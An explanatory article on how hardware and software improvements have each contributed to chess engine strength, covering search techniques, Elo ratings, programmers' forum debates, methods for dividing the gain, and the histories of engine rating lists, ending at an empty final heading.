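# Hardware and software in the progress of chess engines

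## How a chess engine turns computing power into playing strength

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves. In the early 1980s an engine on a home computer played at about the level of a club player. The strongest programs of the time, Cray Blitz on a supercomputer and Belle on purpose-built circuits, were only then earning their first ratings above 2200, the usual threshold for a human master, according to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Engines on ordinary computers are now far out of human reach. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers maintain, describe version 18 as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates that version between 3553 and 3665, depending on the thinking time, and Stockfish 19 has since added up to 44 points in tests against it. Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014,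 is the highest rating any human has reached. (Human and engine ratings come from different groups of players, so the distance between them is only roughly meaningful.)

Over those decades, computers became much faster and programmers rewrote almost every part of the engines. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimate that the computing power chess programs used grew by a factor of about 100 million between 1957 and 2019. Published estimates of software's share of the improvement range from about a tenth to well over half. Explaining why they differ so much starts with what an engine does while it chooses a move.

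### A search on a very small tree

An engine searches ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions where it stops by giving each a score. Each position it visits is a node. Search depth is measured in plies, and a ply is one move by one side.

Suppose White has three legal moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. A search two plies deep ends in nine positions. Say the evaluation function scores them as follows, in pawns, with higher numbers better for White:

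| White's move | After Black's reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Worth of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| C | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.1 |

Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest score in its row. White then picks the most valuable move, which is A. This procedure is called minimax. In a deeper tree, the engine repeats it at every level back to the position on the board, taking the lowest score where Black is to move and the highest where White is.

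The engine can reach the same answer with less work by using alpha-beta pruning. Once it has searched A, White is sure of at least +0.3. The first reply to B scores +0.2, so Black can hold White to +0.2 or less after B. B therefore cannot beat A, whatever the other two replies are worth, and the engine skips them. The first reply to C scores +0.6, which does not rule C out, but the second scores +0.1, which does, so the engine skips the third. It has evaluated six positions instead of nine. Each skip is called a cutoff. The engine carries two bounds through the tree to find these cutoffs. Alpha is the score that White can already count on, and beta is the score to which Black can already hold White.

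How much work alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which the engine tries moves. If the engine had tried Black's best reply to C first, five evaluations would have been enough. If it had searched C first, then B, then A, it would have needed all nine. Programmers therefore put effort into making engines try likely good moves early, such as captures or moves that caused cutoffs elsewhere in the tree.

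### Why speed buys depth slowly

With b legal moves in every position and a search d plies deep, plain minimax evaluates b^d final positions. If the best move always comes first, alpha-beta evaluates b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1, with the first exponent rounded up and the second rounded down when d is odd. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved this in 1975, and Marsland (1986) gives the formula in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*. For b = 3 and d = 2 it gives 5, as in the example. Perfect ordering therefore reduces b^d to roughly b^(d/2), so the same effort reaches about twice the depth. Real chess programs come close to perfect ordering, according to *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*.

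In chess b averages about 35. The numbers become large very soon:

| Depth in plies | Final positions, plain minimax | Final positions, perfect alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 105 million |

Alpha-beta lets an engine search ten plies as quickly as plain minimax would on a computer 26 million times faster. It is a change to the program and requires no new hardware.

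What matters for everything that follows is the effective branching factor, the number by which the work multiplies with each extra ply. Plain minimax has 35. Regan puts good alpha-beta at about 6, close to the square root of 35. If a computer becomes s times faster, the engine gains log(s)/log(b) plies, with b now standing for this effective factor:

| Effective branching factor | Plies gained from a computer 2 times faster | Plies gained from a computer 1,000 times faster |
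|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 17.0 |

An engine with a branching factor of 6 can therefore search less than two extra moves for each side on a machine that is a thousand times faster. Because the gain is so small, programmers have worked hard to reduce the branching factor.

Even a small reduction in the factor helps, and it helps more the deeper the search goes. Cutting the factor from 2.0 to 1.9 saves the engine 40 percent of its work at ten plies, which is equivalent to running it on a computer 1.7 times faster. At thirty plies, the same cut is equivalent to a computer 4.7 times faster, but only a fast computer can search that deep. The value of this software improvement therefore depends on the hardware, which makes it hard to treat hardware and software as separate contributions that add up.

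### Pruning that takes risks

Alpha-beta never changes the result of a search. To get the branching factor much below 6, programmers had to give up that guarantee.

Regan singles out two techniques, late move reductions and the null move, that are usually credited with much of the later software gain. In late move reductions, the engine sorts the moves by how promising they look, searches the first few to full depth and searches the rest less deeply. According to Regan, this technique alone is enough to bring the branching factor under 2. With the null move, the engine lets one side skip its turn and runs a shallower search. If that side still stands well enough for a cutoff, the engine stops searching the position, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well. This assumption fails in the rare positions, mostly endgames, where a player would prefer not to move.

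In 1986, Marsland reviewed the methods then used to discard unpromising moves and concluded that they were generally unreliable and that programmers should avoid them, although he saw every incentive to develop sound ones. The risk was that an engine would discard a key move near the top of the tree. Engines still make this mistake. According to its documentation, Stockfish 15.1 has a branching factor of about 1.5 in deep searches and discards more than 90 percent of moves, so it can miss a short forced mate that plain minimax would find at a much lower depth. It can recover from such mistakes because it searches in rounds, to depth 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, and a later round can consider a move that an earlier one discarded.

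As a result, "depth" now means different things in different programs. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of the project's own measurements, reports that Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49 from the starting position, which corresponds to branching factors of about 1.68 and 1.49 respectively. The two programs examine quite different trees at the same nominal depth, so this ratio does not show that the newer program is equivalent to a computer 338 times faster.

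### Where the search stops, and what it remembers

A search that stops at a fixed depth makes gross errors. If the last move in a line is queen takes pawn, the evaluation function counts an extra pawn even if the opponent can capture the queen on the next move. Engines therefore continue from such positions with a quiescence search, which follows only captures, and sometimes checks and promotions, until the position is quiet enough to score.

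This solves much of the problem but not all of it. Marsland describes a position in which Black must eventually lose the queen but can delay the loss by giving up pawns one after another. In an eight-ply search, Black may appear to save the queen by giving up four pawns, because the capture of the queen now lies beyond the search depth. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Searching deeper pushes the horizon back, which is one of the clearest ways that computing power improves play.

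Engines also save work by storing search results in a transposition table, or hash table, because different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position. Each entry holds the score, the depth of the search behind it, the best move, and whether the score is exact or only a bound. When the position comes up again and the stored search went deep enough, the engine can skip the subtree. If the stored search was too shallow, the stored move is still a good one to try first, and better move ordering produces more cutoffs. This is why searching in rounds adds so little time. Marsland writes that early experimenters were surprised to find that searching to depths 1, 2, 3 and onward often took less time than going straight to the final depth.

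### Two kinds of evaluation

For most of the history of computer chess, programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand, as a sum of terms that a chess player would recognize. Regan gives typical values of 3 to 3.5 pawns for a knight or bishop, about 5 for a rook and 8.5 to 10 for a queen, with adjustments for factors such as doubled pawns, mobility and king safety. Programmers chose the terms and, in later years, set their weights using huge numbers of test games.

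In August 2020 Stockfish added a different kind of evaluation, NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", which programmers had first developed for shogi (Japanese chess). As Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, a small network computes the score from basic facts about the position, without programmers having to specify chess concepts. The network learned from millions of positions that an engine had scored by searching them to moderate depth. A single move changes only a few of the inputs, so the engine can update part of the network's calculation instead of redoing all of it, and the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor. It is still slower than the handcrafted evaluation. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* gives rough figures of 100 million positions per second before the change and 50 million after. Despite the slower search, the engine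 played about 90 rating points better.

### What a rating point is

Those points are on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If d is now the rating difference, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. A gap of 70 points gives 0.60, so the stronger side should take about 60 points from 100 games. A gap of 200 gives 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. For a sense of scale, when Ken Thompson played Belle against itself at different shallow depths, Regan reports, each extra ply was worth about 200 points.

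The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player in a group leaves all the predictions unchanged. A rating on its own therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the rating of at least one player as an anchor, and ratings from groups with different anchors are not directly comparable. This is a persistent problem with rating lists for computers.

Draws compress the rating differences between strong engines, which draw most of their games from ordinary starting positions. The Stockfish documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scores 58.5 percent, which the Elo formula converts to a gap of about 60 points. Without the draws, the score would be 19 to 2 and the gap would be about 390 points.

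In the first tests of NNUE, the new version's ratio of wins to losses rose with more computing power, but its Elo lead shrank slightly. On one processor thread and at a very fast pace, it won 2.8 games for each loss, drew 45 percent of its games, and led by 93 Elo. With eight threads and twice the time, it won 4.8 games for each loss, drew 61 percent, and led by 89 Elo.

Testers can get around some of this by starting games from positions that already favor one side, with the engines taking turns on the better side. But the choice of openings also affects the measured gain. At one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, the Stockfish project measured version 17 as 164 Elo points stronger than version 14 from unbalanced openings and 72 points stronger from balanced ones. A claim that software gained so many Elo points is therefore hard to interpret without the match conditions.

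### What counts as hardware and what counts as software

Computing power here means the amount of calculation available for a move, which is the machine's speed multiplied by the thinking time. A hardware gain is the strength an unchanged program gains when a better computer lets it visit more nodes in the same time. A software gain is the strength gained by switching to a new program with the same computing power.

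Memory is also part of the hardware, although nodes per second does not measure it. When the Stockfish project cut the transposition table of version 15.1 from 256 megabytes to 1, the engine lost about 95 rating points in games of four minutes plus 2.4 seconds per move.

The definitions count faster code as software, even though it increases speed just as a new processor does. The partial updating in NNUE is an example. With it switched off, Stockfish fell from about 1.29 million nodes per second to 0.70 million on the same processor, a drop of 46 percent, and lost about 68 points. From the node count alone, a reader could not tell whether the code or the processor had changed.

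Nodes are a bad unit for comparing programs. More nodes per second make any one version of Stockfish stronger, as Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* page notes. But a difference in node rates between two versions doesn't show which is better, because a node may take more computation in one than in the other. Comparing them by time on the same machine is safer. By that measure, the project says, Stockfish 17 produces analysis of about the same quality as Stockfish 14 at least six times faster.

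## What it means to divide a gain between hardware and software

A hardware gain is measured with an unchanged program, and a software gain at unchanged computing power. The program can be the old one or the new one, and the computing power can be that of the old machine or the new one. Chess programmers argued about hardware and software for years, partly because they made these choices differently and often without stating them.

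### The dispute on TalkChess

In 2008 CRoberson posted *Hardware vs Software* on TalkChess, a forum for chess engine programmers. The post reported a conversation with Robert Hyatt, who had worked on Cray Blitz and then written the free engine Crafty. Hyatt thought hardware had done more for playing strength than software over the previous twenty years. CRoberson disagreed. He put the branching factor at 4 in the early 1990s and at 2 in 2008, which makes a 20-ply search smaller by a factor of 4^20/2^20, or about a million. He doubted that computers had become a million times faster since 1992.

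Uri Blass also thought that software mattered more, but he rejected this argument because a program that prunes more plays worse at the same depth. Hyatt agreed with him on that point. Hyatt had switched off late move reductions and the null move, which he considered the two biggest search improvements of the previous fifteen years, and Crafty had lost only about 120 points.

Some of the disagreement was about what to count. Elsewhere in *Hardware vs Software*, Hyatt counted as software improvements only new ideas that would help programs in general. He left out the tuning of old ideas, which had produced much of Crafty's progress. Don, as the programmer who wrote the engine Komodo calls himself in his posts, wanted to count everything that programmers do. When he rewrote Komodo and the new version played clearly worse, he kept finding speedups and refinements that he had forgotten to carry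 over, each of them small but significant in combination.

The two men also disagreed about parallel search, which lets an engine use several processors, in a September 2010 thread with Corbit titled *harware vs software advances*. Don called it software engineering. Hyatt answered that he had run a parallel search in 1978, so it could not be a software gain of the years since 1995, whereas the extra processors were new hardware. He also wanted to credit hardware with any change that a programmer makes just to exploit a new chip, but he called dividing the credit messy. He suggested that the chip might get 66 percent and the programmer 33 percent when a programmer adapts a program to new hardware, and the reverse when the programmer adds something that older machines were too slow for.

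In the 2008 discussion *Hardware vs Software*, he had already proposed a separate category for software features that only better hardware makes possible. His example was an aggressive form of the null move, which he thought would fail on a 60 MHz Pentium because the search would be too shallow. Blass thought it would work there too, at tournament speed. When Don asked whether hardware or software should get the credit for such features, michiguel replied that neither should, calling it "a synergistic effect."

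In *Final results*, posted in 2010 under the name bob, Hyatt compared Crafty 10.18, from 1995, with Crafty 23.4 on the same modern hardware, with about 30,000 games in each run. The new version was 360 rating points stronger. To estimate the gain from hardware, he compared the 1995 program's speed on a 90 MHz Pentium, 20,000 nodes per second, with its speed on a six-core Intel i7, 30 million. He reduced the second figure to 22.5 million because six processors do not search six times as effectively as one, then rounded the ratio to 1,024, which is ten doublings. Halving the old program's thinking time lowered its rating by 76 points, and halving it again lowered it by another 88. At roughly 80 points per doubling, ten doublings come to 800 points, so Hyatt attributed two thirds of the total gain to hardware. He didn't particularly trust either the 360 or the 800, but he was fairly sure of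 the ratio between them.

Don, in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, had taken Hyatt's interim results and reached the opposite verdict. Crafty had been among the best programs in 1995, but by 2010 it was some 300 points behind the leader, Rybka. Don added those points to the software gain and valued a doubling of speed at 60 points. The two calculations look like this, with the last two rows worked out from the others where the authors did not give them:

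| | Hyatt | Don |
|---|---|---|
| Software gain | 360 Elo | 377 + 300 = 677 Elo |
| Increase in computer speed | 1,024 times | 1,500 times |
| Value of one doubling | 80 Elo | 60 Elo |
| Hardware gain in Elo | 800 | 633 |
| Software gain as an increase in speed | 23 times | about 2,500 times |

Hardware accounts for 69 percent of the Elo gain by Hyatt's numbers and 48 percent by Don's. Don's extra 300 points account for most of the difference. Including them seems right if the question is about chess engines in general, and BubbaTough, in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, thought it unlikely that any one program would be state of the art in both periods. But Don's majority for software also depends on his lower value for a doubling. With 677 points for software and Hyatt's 800 for hardware, hardware would still be ahead, at 54 percent.

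Don also thought 1,500 was far too high. His own comparison, using an old program called Rebel, showed a speedup of about 100 on one processor, and he objected that the Pentium had not been the fastest workstation of 1995. Hyatt replied that if they were going to leave ordinary PCs, he would choose the Cray T932, a supercomputer he considered faster than any single-chip PC of 2010. The hardware gain, he said, would then be zero. The hardware gain therefore depends on which machines count as typical. PCs are a sensible choice, since nearly everyone on the forum used them in both years.

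### Four combinations instead of two

Don and Hyatt did agree that running a new program on an old machine gives a different answer from running an old program on a new machine. Don added that people could choose whichever comparison suited their case. Hyatt expected the two answers to be far apart, because programmers fit each program to the machines of its time. In *harware vs software advances*, he concluded that he would have to run both programs on both machines.

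Let R(program, machine) be the rating of a program on a machine. The following ratings are invented:

| | Old machine | New machine | Hardware effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2500 | 2800 | 300 |
| New program | 2900 | 3500 | 600 |
| Software effect | 400 | 700 | |

The hardware effect is the difference between the machines for a given program, and the software effect is the difference between the programs on a given machine. Here each effect has two values. The new program gains more from the new machine than the old program does, and the amount by which it gains more is the interaction:

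interaction = R(new, new) − R(new, old) − R(old, new) + R(old, old)

In the example this is 3500 − 2900 − 2800 + 2500 = 300 points. It is also the difference between the two software effects, 700 − 400.

Total progress is 1,000 points, from 2500 to 3500. If hardware is counted first, moving the old program to the new machine adds 300 points, and the new program adds the remaining 700. Hardware's share is 30 percent. If hardware is counted last, installing the new program on the old machine adds 400 points, and the new machine adds the remaining 600. Hardware's share is then 60 percent. Both calculations are correct and use the same four ratings. They differ only because 300 of the points require both the new program and the new machine, and the first calculation credits those points to software while the second credits them to hardware.

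Averaging over the two orders credits hardware with (300 + 600)/2 = 450 points, or 45 percent, which splits the interaction equally. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses the same method for three factors, averaging over all six orders. The results are called Shapley values, after a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain.

The average is a convention, although a reasonable one. In reality, programs and machines improved in many small steps. Suppose that the interaction in the example builds up smoothly, so that a program that is a fraction s of the way from old to new, on a machine that is a fraction h of the way, has the rating

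R = 2500 + 400s + 300h + 300sh

If s and h rise together, adding up the hardware steps gives hardware 450 points. If software lags, and has come only a quarter of the way when hardware has come half (s = h²), hardware gets 400. Knowing all four ratings is therefore not enough to divide the gain, because the division also depends on the actual sequence of improvements.

The interaction also depends on the rating scale. If draws from balanced openings had reduced the top rating in the example from 3500 to 3200, the interaction would be zero, and hardware's share would be 43 percent in either order. With a top rating of 3100, the interaction would be negative, and hardware's share would be larger when hardware is counted first than when it is counted second.

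Hyatt's *Final results* covers only three of the four combinations. He measured the value of speed on the old program and the value of the new program on modern hardware, so his two thirds is hardware's share when hardware is counted first. The missing rating is for Crafty 23.4 at 1995 speed. Hyatt decided not to slow the programs down that far because he would have needed much weaker opponents and expected to learn nothing from it. Without that rating, nobody can calculate the interaction for Crafty or tell whether counting software first would have favored hardware or software. VandeWettering (2014) later repeated the two-to-one split in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, cautioning that it applied to Crafty.

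### Measuring software in computing power

Another approach is to fix a strength and compare the computing power that each program needs to reach it. Let C_old(r) be the computing power with which the old program plays at rating r, and C_new(r) the same for the new program. The compute-equivalent gain is

G(r) = C_old(r)/C_new(r)

If G(r) is 100, the new program plays at strength r with a hundredth of the computing power the old one needs. This measure doesn't require an Elo value for a doubling of speed. But the result depends on r unless the two programs gain from speed in the same way.

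Suppose that the new machine in the example is 1,024 times faster than the old one, and that each doubling of computing power is always worth the same number of points to a given program. The old program then gains 30 points per doubling and the new one 60. Extending both lines gives the following values, with computing power in multiples of the old machine's:

| Strength r | Old program needs | New program needs | G(r) |
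|---|---|---|---|
| 2500 | 1 | 0.01 | about 100 |
| 2800 | 1,024 | 0.31 | about 3,250 |
| 2900 | 10,300 | 1 | about 10,300 |
| 3500 | 10.8 billion | 1,024 | about 10.6 million |

The same pair of programs yields a gain of a hundred or of ten million. To see why, write the old program's rating as a + k·log₂C and the new program's as b + m·log₂C. Then

log₂G(r) = (r − a)/k − (r − b)/m

G is the same at every strength r only if k = m. The two lines are then parallel, and G = 2^((b − a)/k). If both programs in the example gained 60 points per doubling, G would be about 100 at every strength. Even when the relationships are not straight lines, log₂G(r) is the horizontal distance between the two curves that plot strength against the logarithm of computing power, and it is constant only if one curve is the other shifted sideways.

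If the old program's rating levels off, the gain has no upper limit. Suppose the rating approaches 3200 but never passes it, however fast the computer. Then C_old(r) grows without bound as r approaches 3200, and no amount of computing power will bring the old program to 3500. Erdil and Besiroglu point out the same problem in image recognition, where early models might need arbitrary amounts of computing power to match recent ones. There is also no R(new, old) if the new program needs more memory than the old machine has.

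Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two matches that would measure G at both ends. In one, the old engine plays on its native hardware, and the tester looks for the least computing power with which the new engine can still beat it. In the other, the new engine plays on its native hardware, and the tester looks for the computing power the old engine would need to beat it. In the invented example, the matches would give the gains of about 100 and about 10 million. Christiano interprets the smaller gain as improvement at the task programmers wrote the old engine for. The larger gain also includes adaptation, meaning improvement that helps mainly on bigger computers. He notes that the smaller gain can understate what programmers can do, because they stopped working on engines for slow machines.

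Researchers measuring progress in neural networks have found the same dependence. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of computing power instead of a single number. In its comparison of two language model designs, the newer one was 7.9 times as efficient as the older at an easy performance threshold and 29 times as efficient at a harder one.

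### Elo, orders of magnitude and years

Software's share can therefore be a share of the rating points gained or a share of the orders of magnitude. The second measure compares the compute-equivalent gain with the increase in computer speed. In the invented example, hardware supplied ten doublings. Software supplied the equivalent of 6.7 more at a strength of 2500, or 40 percent of the total, and 23.3 more at 3500, or 70 percent. These percentages equal software's two shares of the Elo points only because every doubling is worth the same to a given program.

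The two shares no longer agree once the curves bend. If the old program still reaches 2800 on the new machine but can never pass 3200, all four ratings stay the same. Software's share of the Elo points is therefore still 40 or 70 percent, depending on whether hardware or software is upgraded first. But its share of the orders of magnitude at 3500 is 100 percent, because no increase in speed could bring the old program to that rating. The share of Elo divides the points gained between two actual dates, while the share of the orders of magnitude depends on how much extra computing power would have been needed without the new program, which can be far more than anyone ever had.

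A third measure is how long a programmer would have had to wait for faster computers to bring the same improvement. In 2008, when he still sided with Hyatt, Don guessed that a programmer who went back in time with modern knowledge could gain no more than by waiting a couple of years for computers to double in speed. In 2010 he calculated that software had contributed the equivalent of 11.3 doublings, which would take 17 years at Hyatt's rate of ten doublings in fifteen years. Don had changed his mind, but his guess was also about modern ideas on old, slow machines, while his calculation used ratings from modern machines.

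The number of years a gain is worth also depends on how fast computers improve. A 100-fold gain is worth 13 years if computers double in speed every two years and 20 years if they double every three, although the program is the same in both cases.

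## What computer rating lists show across four decades

Volunteers have rated chess engines against each other since 1984, and their lists are the longest record of how engines improved. A list can help separate the effects of hardware and software only if it is clear how much computing power each engine had. The Swedish list's testers moved to faster machines over the years, so its ratings reflect improvements in both hardware and software. CCRL, a younger group, adjusts thinking time so that every machine does about as much work as one reference computer, which reduces the effect of hardware differences on its ratings.

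### The Swedish list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) began as a group of subscribers to a computer chess magazine called PLY and published its first public rating list there in 1984, according to the blog post *SSDF* (2012). SSDF explained in a 1995 Q&A that its members played the games at home, on their own computers or on chess computers that vendors lent them. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played well over 40,000 games. The time limit was 40 moves in two hours, a normal pace for human tournaments.

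A standard match had 20 games. A match between two PC programs required two PCs, so that each program could keep calculating during its opponent's turn. Each program also used its own opening book, a stored collection of opening moves, and some programmers filled these books with lines that would beat particular rivals. SSDF disliked the practice but saw no fair way to forbid it. Instead, its testers included older opponents that a programmer was unlikely to have prepared for.

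SSDF calculated a program's rating by applying the Elo formula to its opponents' average rating and its score against them. A program that scored 60 percent against opponents averaging 2300 would get about 2370. SSDF set the level of the whole list using several hundred tournament games between computers and Swedish players. Each rating applied to a program running on a particular machine. For example, Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium had a rating of 2440, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2391 to 2494.

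During 1993 and 1994, about half of the testers with PCs had slow 486 processors and half had fast ones. They lacked the time to test every program on both, so SSDF gave the fast machines to the programs it expected to be strongest. Hiarcs 2, which had just won the world championship in Munich, had to run at 33 MHz and was rated 2208. SSDF thought it would have reached 2250 at most on the faster processor. Assigning machines this way tended to put the best programs on the best hardware, in addition to the general move to newer machines. By the end of 2020, the newest test machine was an eight-core 3.6 GHz AMD Ryzen (*The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*, 2020).

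### Lists that hold the hardware still

The testers of CCRL, short for Computer Chess Rating Lists, also use whatever machines they own, but they first run a benchmark and adjust the time limit to the result. In the early years, the benchmark was a fixed test with the engine Crafty. It took 48 seconds on the reference PC, a 2.4 GHz Athlon, for which the time limit was 40 minutes for 40 moves. A tester whose PC needed 55 seconds gave the engines 46 minutes. The group's fastest machine at one point needed 28 seconds, which corresponds to a limit of 23 minutes. The main list now uses the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K, a processor from 2013, and the benchmark engine is Stockfish 10.

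CCRL also rules out several advantages that SSDF allows. Engines in a match play with their own opening books switched off and use the same general books, which stop after at most 12 moves. They may not think during the opponent's turn or learn from earlier games. A normal match has 30 games, and the testers avoid pairings with an expected gap of more than about 400 points. A program called Bayeselo then calculates all the ratings together from all the games. Since only engines play, the overall level of the ratings is set by convention.

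Under these rules, new and old engines get about the same computing power, so increases in the top rating come mainly from better software. Hardware still has some effect, because the benchmark uses one processor and CCRL credits engines that can use more. The leader on the blitz list that CCRL (2026) computed in May was Stockfish 17.1 running on eight processors, at 3792. The benchmark also uses Stockfish 10, which has no neural network, so it does not measure how well a processor runs NNUE. This limitation is greater for Lc0, which runs a large network on a graphics card. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) includes Lc0 with an RTX 5050 card, and no test of the main processor can measure how much computing power that card adds.

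A third group, the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT), runs similar lists at several time limits. Schüle (2025) reported in *CEGT* that the group had passed two million games at 40 moves in 20 minutes. With a thousand or more games each, new entries there typically have rating margins of about ±17 points.

### Fifty points a year

At the end of 1984, the Novag Super Constellation, a dedicated chess computer with a 4 MHz processor, led the SSDF list with a rating of 1631. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that the top year-end rating rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, by about 50 points a year. Stockfish 13 led *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) with a rating of 3578, an average gain of 53 points a year since the Super Constellation.

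AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the same series for sudden jumps. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. It found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The one that stood out, in 2008, equaled four years. The data came from Wikipedia's table of SSDF leaders, which AI Impacts did not verify.

Faster machines and better programs could each have produced a smooth line, so the line does not show how much of the gain came from hardware. But hardware must have contributed a lot. According to SSDF, doubling the clock speed was worth about 70 points, both in the mid-1980s and in 1995. The Super Constellation ran at 4 MHz, and the Athlon PCs that SSDF used in 2007 ran at 1,200 MHz. That is 8.2 doublings, or about 580 points by SSDF's rule. A gain of 50 points a year over 23 years would be about twice that. Hardware's true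 contribution could be larger, since an Athlon does far more work per clock cycle than a chess computer from 1984. It could also be smaller if later doublings were worth less than 70 points. Grace also considers it plausible that hardware contributed about half, though the evidence is very noisy.

### The jump of 2008

In 2008 SSDF replaced its 1,200 MHz Athlon machines with 2.4 GHz PCs that had four processor cores and a 64-bit operating system. On the same list, the engine Deep Rybka 3 took the lead from an older version, Rybka 2.3.1. The top rating rose sharply, but the timing alone does not show whether the new machines or the new engine caused the rise.

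Grace used two comparisons to separate the effects of hardware and software. The average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points from the change in hardware. Most of those programs were not new, so this gain is an estimate of the hardware's contribution. CCRL and CEGT had not changed their hardware, but their top ratings also jumped when the new Rybka arrived. The jump on the SSDF list was about 120 points larger than theirs. Grace concluded that SSDF had introduced new hardware and a much better engine at the same time, and that each had produced a large jump.

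The figures are consistent, but 120 points is an average over many programs. "Deep" was the usual label for engines that could use several processors, and many programs of the time could use only one, so Deep Rybka 3 probably gained more than the average program from a four-core machine. Some of its lead would then come from an interaction between program and machine, and measuring that would require a rating for Deep Rybka 3 on the old Athlon.

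The same problem affects Grace's attempt to split up the 120 points. In CCRL's ratings for Rybka, doubling the number of processors appeared to add 30 to 60 points and moving to a 64-bit system about 30. Two doublings and the 64-bit system then account for 90 to 150 points, and Grace attributed the remaining 0 to 30 to the doubled clock speed. That is far below SSDF's 70 points, probably because the calculation subtracts Rybka's gains from an average over all programs, some of which gained nothing from the extra cores or the 64-bit system.

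CCRL gives a cleaner measure of software progress. On equivalent hardware, Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, had a rating of 2892 and Rybka 4.1 had 3102, a gain of 210 points. By 2013 the best engine with the same number of processors was a version of Komodo, rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1. That is a gain of 37 points a year over seven years without faster hardware. Grace warns against applying this figure to other periods, since nearly all of the gain came in a single jump in 2008. The figure may also be too low, because CCRL's reference PC in 2013 was still the Athlon it had adopted in January 2007, so the ratings leave out most of the gains from adapting engines to faster computers.

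### Why ratings from distant years are hard to compare

The simplest problem is that the organizers change the scale. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, SSDF lowered the ratings on its whole list seven times between 1985 and 2000, by about 280 points in total. The last change subtracted 100 points because the top engines' ratings seemed too high compared with those of humans. Comparing one engine's rating from a 1999 list with another's from a 2001 list therefore hides two years of average progress. Grace found a similar break in the CEGT data at the start of 2012, when all the top engines fell by around 200 points at once. This must have been a change of method, because the software of 2011 was still available in 2012.

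Some changes also alter the rating differences within a list. Bayeselo calculates ratings using values for the size of White's advantage and how often equal engines draw. For years CCRL used the program's default values. When it had Bayeselo estimate both from the games instead, the rating gap between the top and bottom of each list widened. This increased every estimate of progress from those lists, although the engines had not played any differently. According to a poster in the forum thread *CCRL question re bayeselo*, it is no longer known how another pair of values, taken from old blitz games, was derived.

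Engines from distant years have also played almost no games against each other. The Super Constellation and Stockfish 13 are 1,947 points apart on the SSDF list, so under the Elo formula the weaker engine would be expected to score one point in about 74,000 games. Nobody plays such a match, so the gap is the sum of at least five smaller ones, each based on games between engines within about 400 points of each other. Random errors in these steps partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up. SSDF noticed that the distance between the top and bottom of its list shrank as more games came in, and suspected a flaw in the Elo system. If every step came out 5 percent too small, the whole gap would be about 100 points too small.

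Draws compress the rating gaps between strong engines and also limit how large those gaps can get. *CCRL draw percentage?*, by clumma, reports a sample of CCRL games in which Komodo 8, from 2014, drew 49 percent of its games and Stockfish 7, from 2016, drew 60 percent. An engine that draws 60 percent of its games and wins the rest scores 70 percent, which puts it only 147 rating points above its opponents. As long as the draw rate stays at that level, better software cannot produce a larger gap.

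The choice of openings still matters for recent versions. In the project's own tests, Stockfish 18 was up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17. In a private tournament by SCCT (2026), which used what the tester calls strong openings, the two versions finished three points apart, with a margin of error of five points on each rating. They drew almost three quarters of their games, and most of their opponents were other versions of Stockfish.

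Tests between versions of the same engine tend to overstate improvement, a bias known as self-play inflation. The versions share most of their code and therefore most of their weaknesses, so if the newer one has fixed a single weakness, it can exploit that weakness in the older one in game after game. Unrelated engines have different strengths and test other parts of the program, so the same improvement usually brings fewer points against them. CCRL and CEGT are therefore better guides to long-term progress than the sum of the gains that an engine's developers announce with each release. The same bias can affect a direct match between distant versions, such as Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13.

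The latest release illustrates the difference between the two kinds of evidence. Stockfish 19 came out on 5 September 2026, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). The developers measured its gain in games against Stockfish 18, and CCRL was just starting its own tests that day. Banks reported that Stockfish 18 led CCRL's list for Chess324, a variant with 324 starting positions, with a rating of 3829. On CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, Stockfish 18 was second to an engine called Reckless, but its rating of 4093 was 264 points higher than on the Chess324 list.

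Human ratings cannot settle the matter either. In 1995, SSDF already found it increasingly difficult to arrange meaningful games between people and the best programs, and it estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher than Swedish ones for the same strength. The gap between people and engines has since grown so large that games can hardly measure it. According to the Stockfish documentation, a human would have to play the engine long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

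### Rating the moves instead of the results

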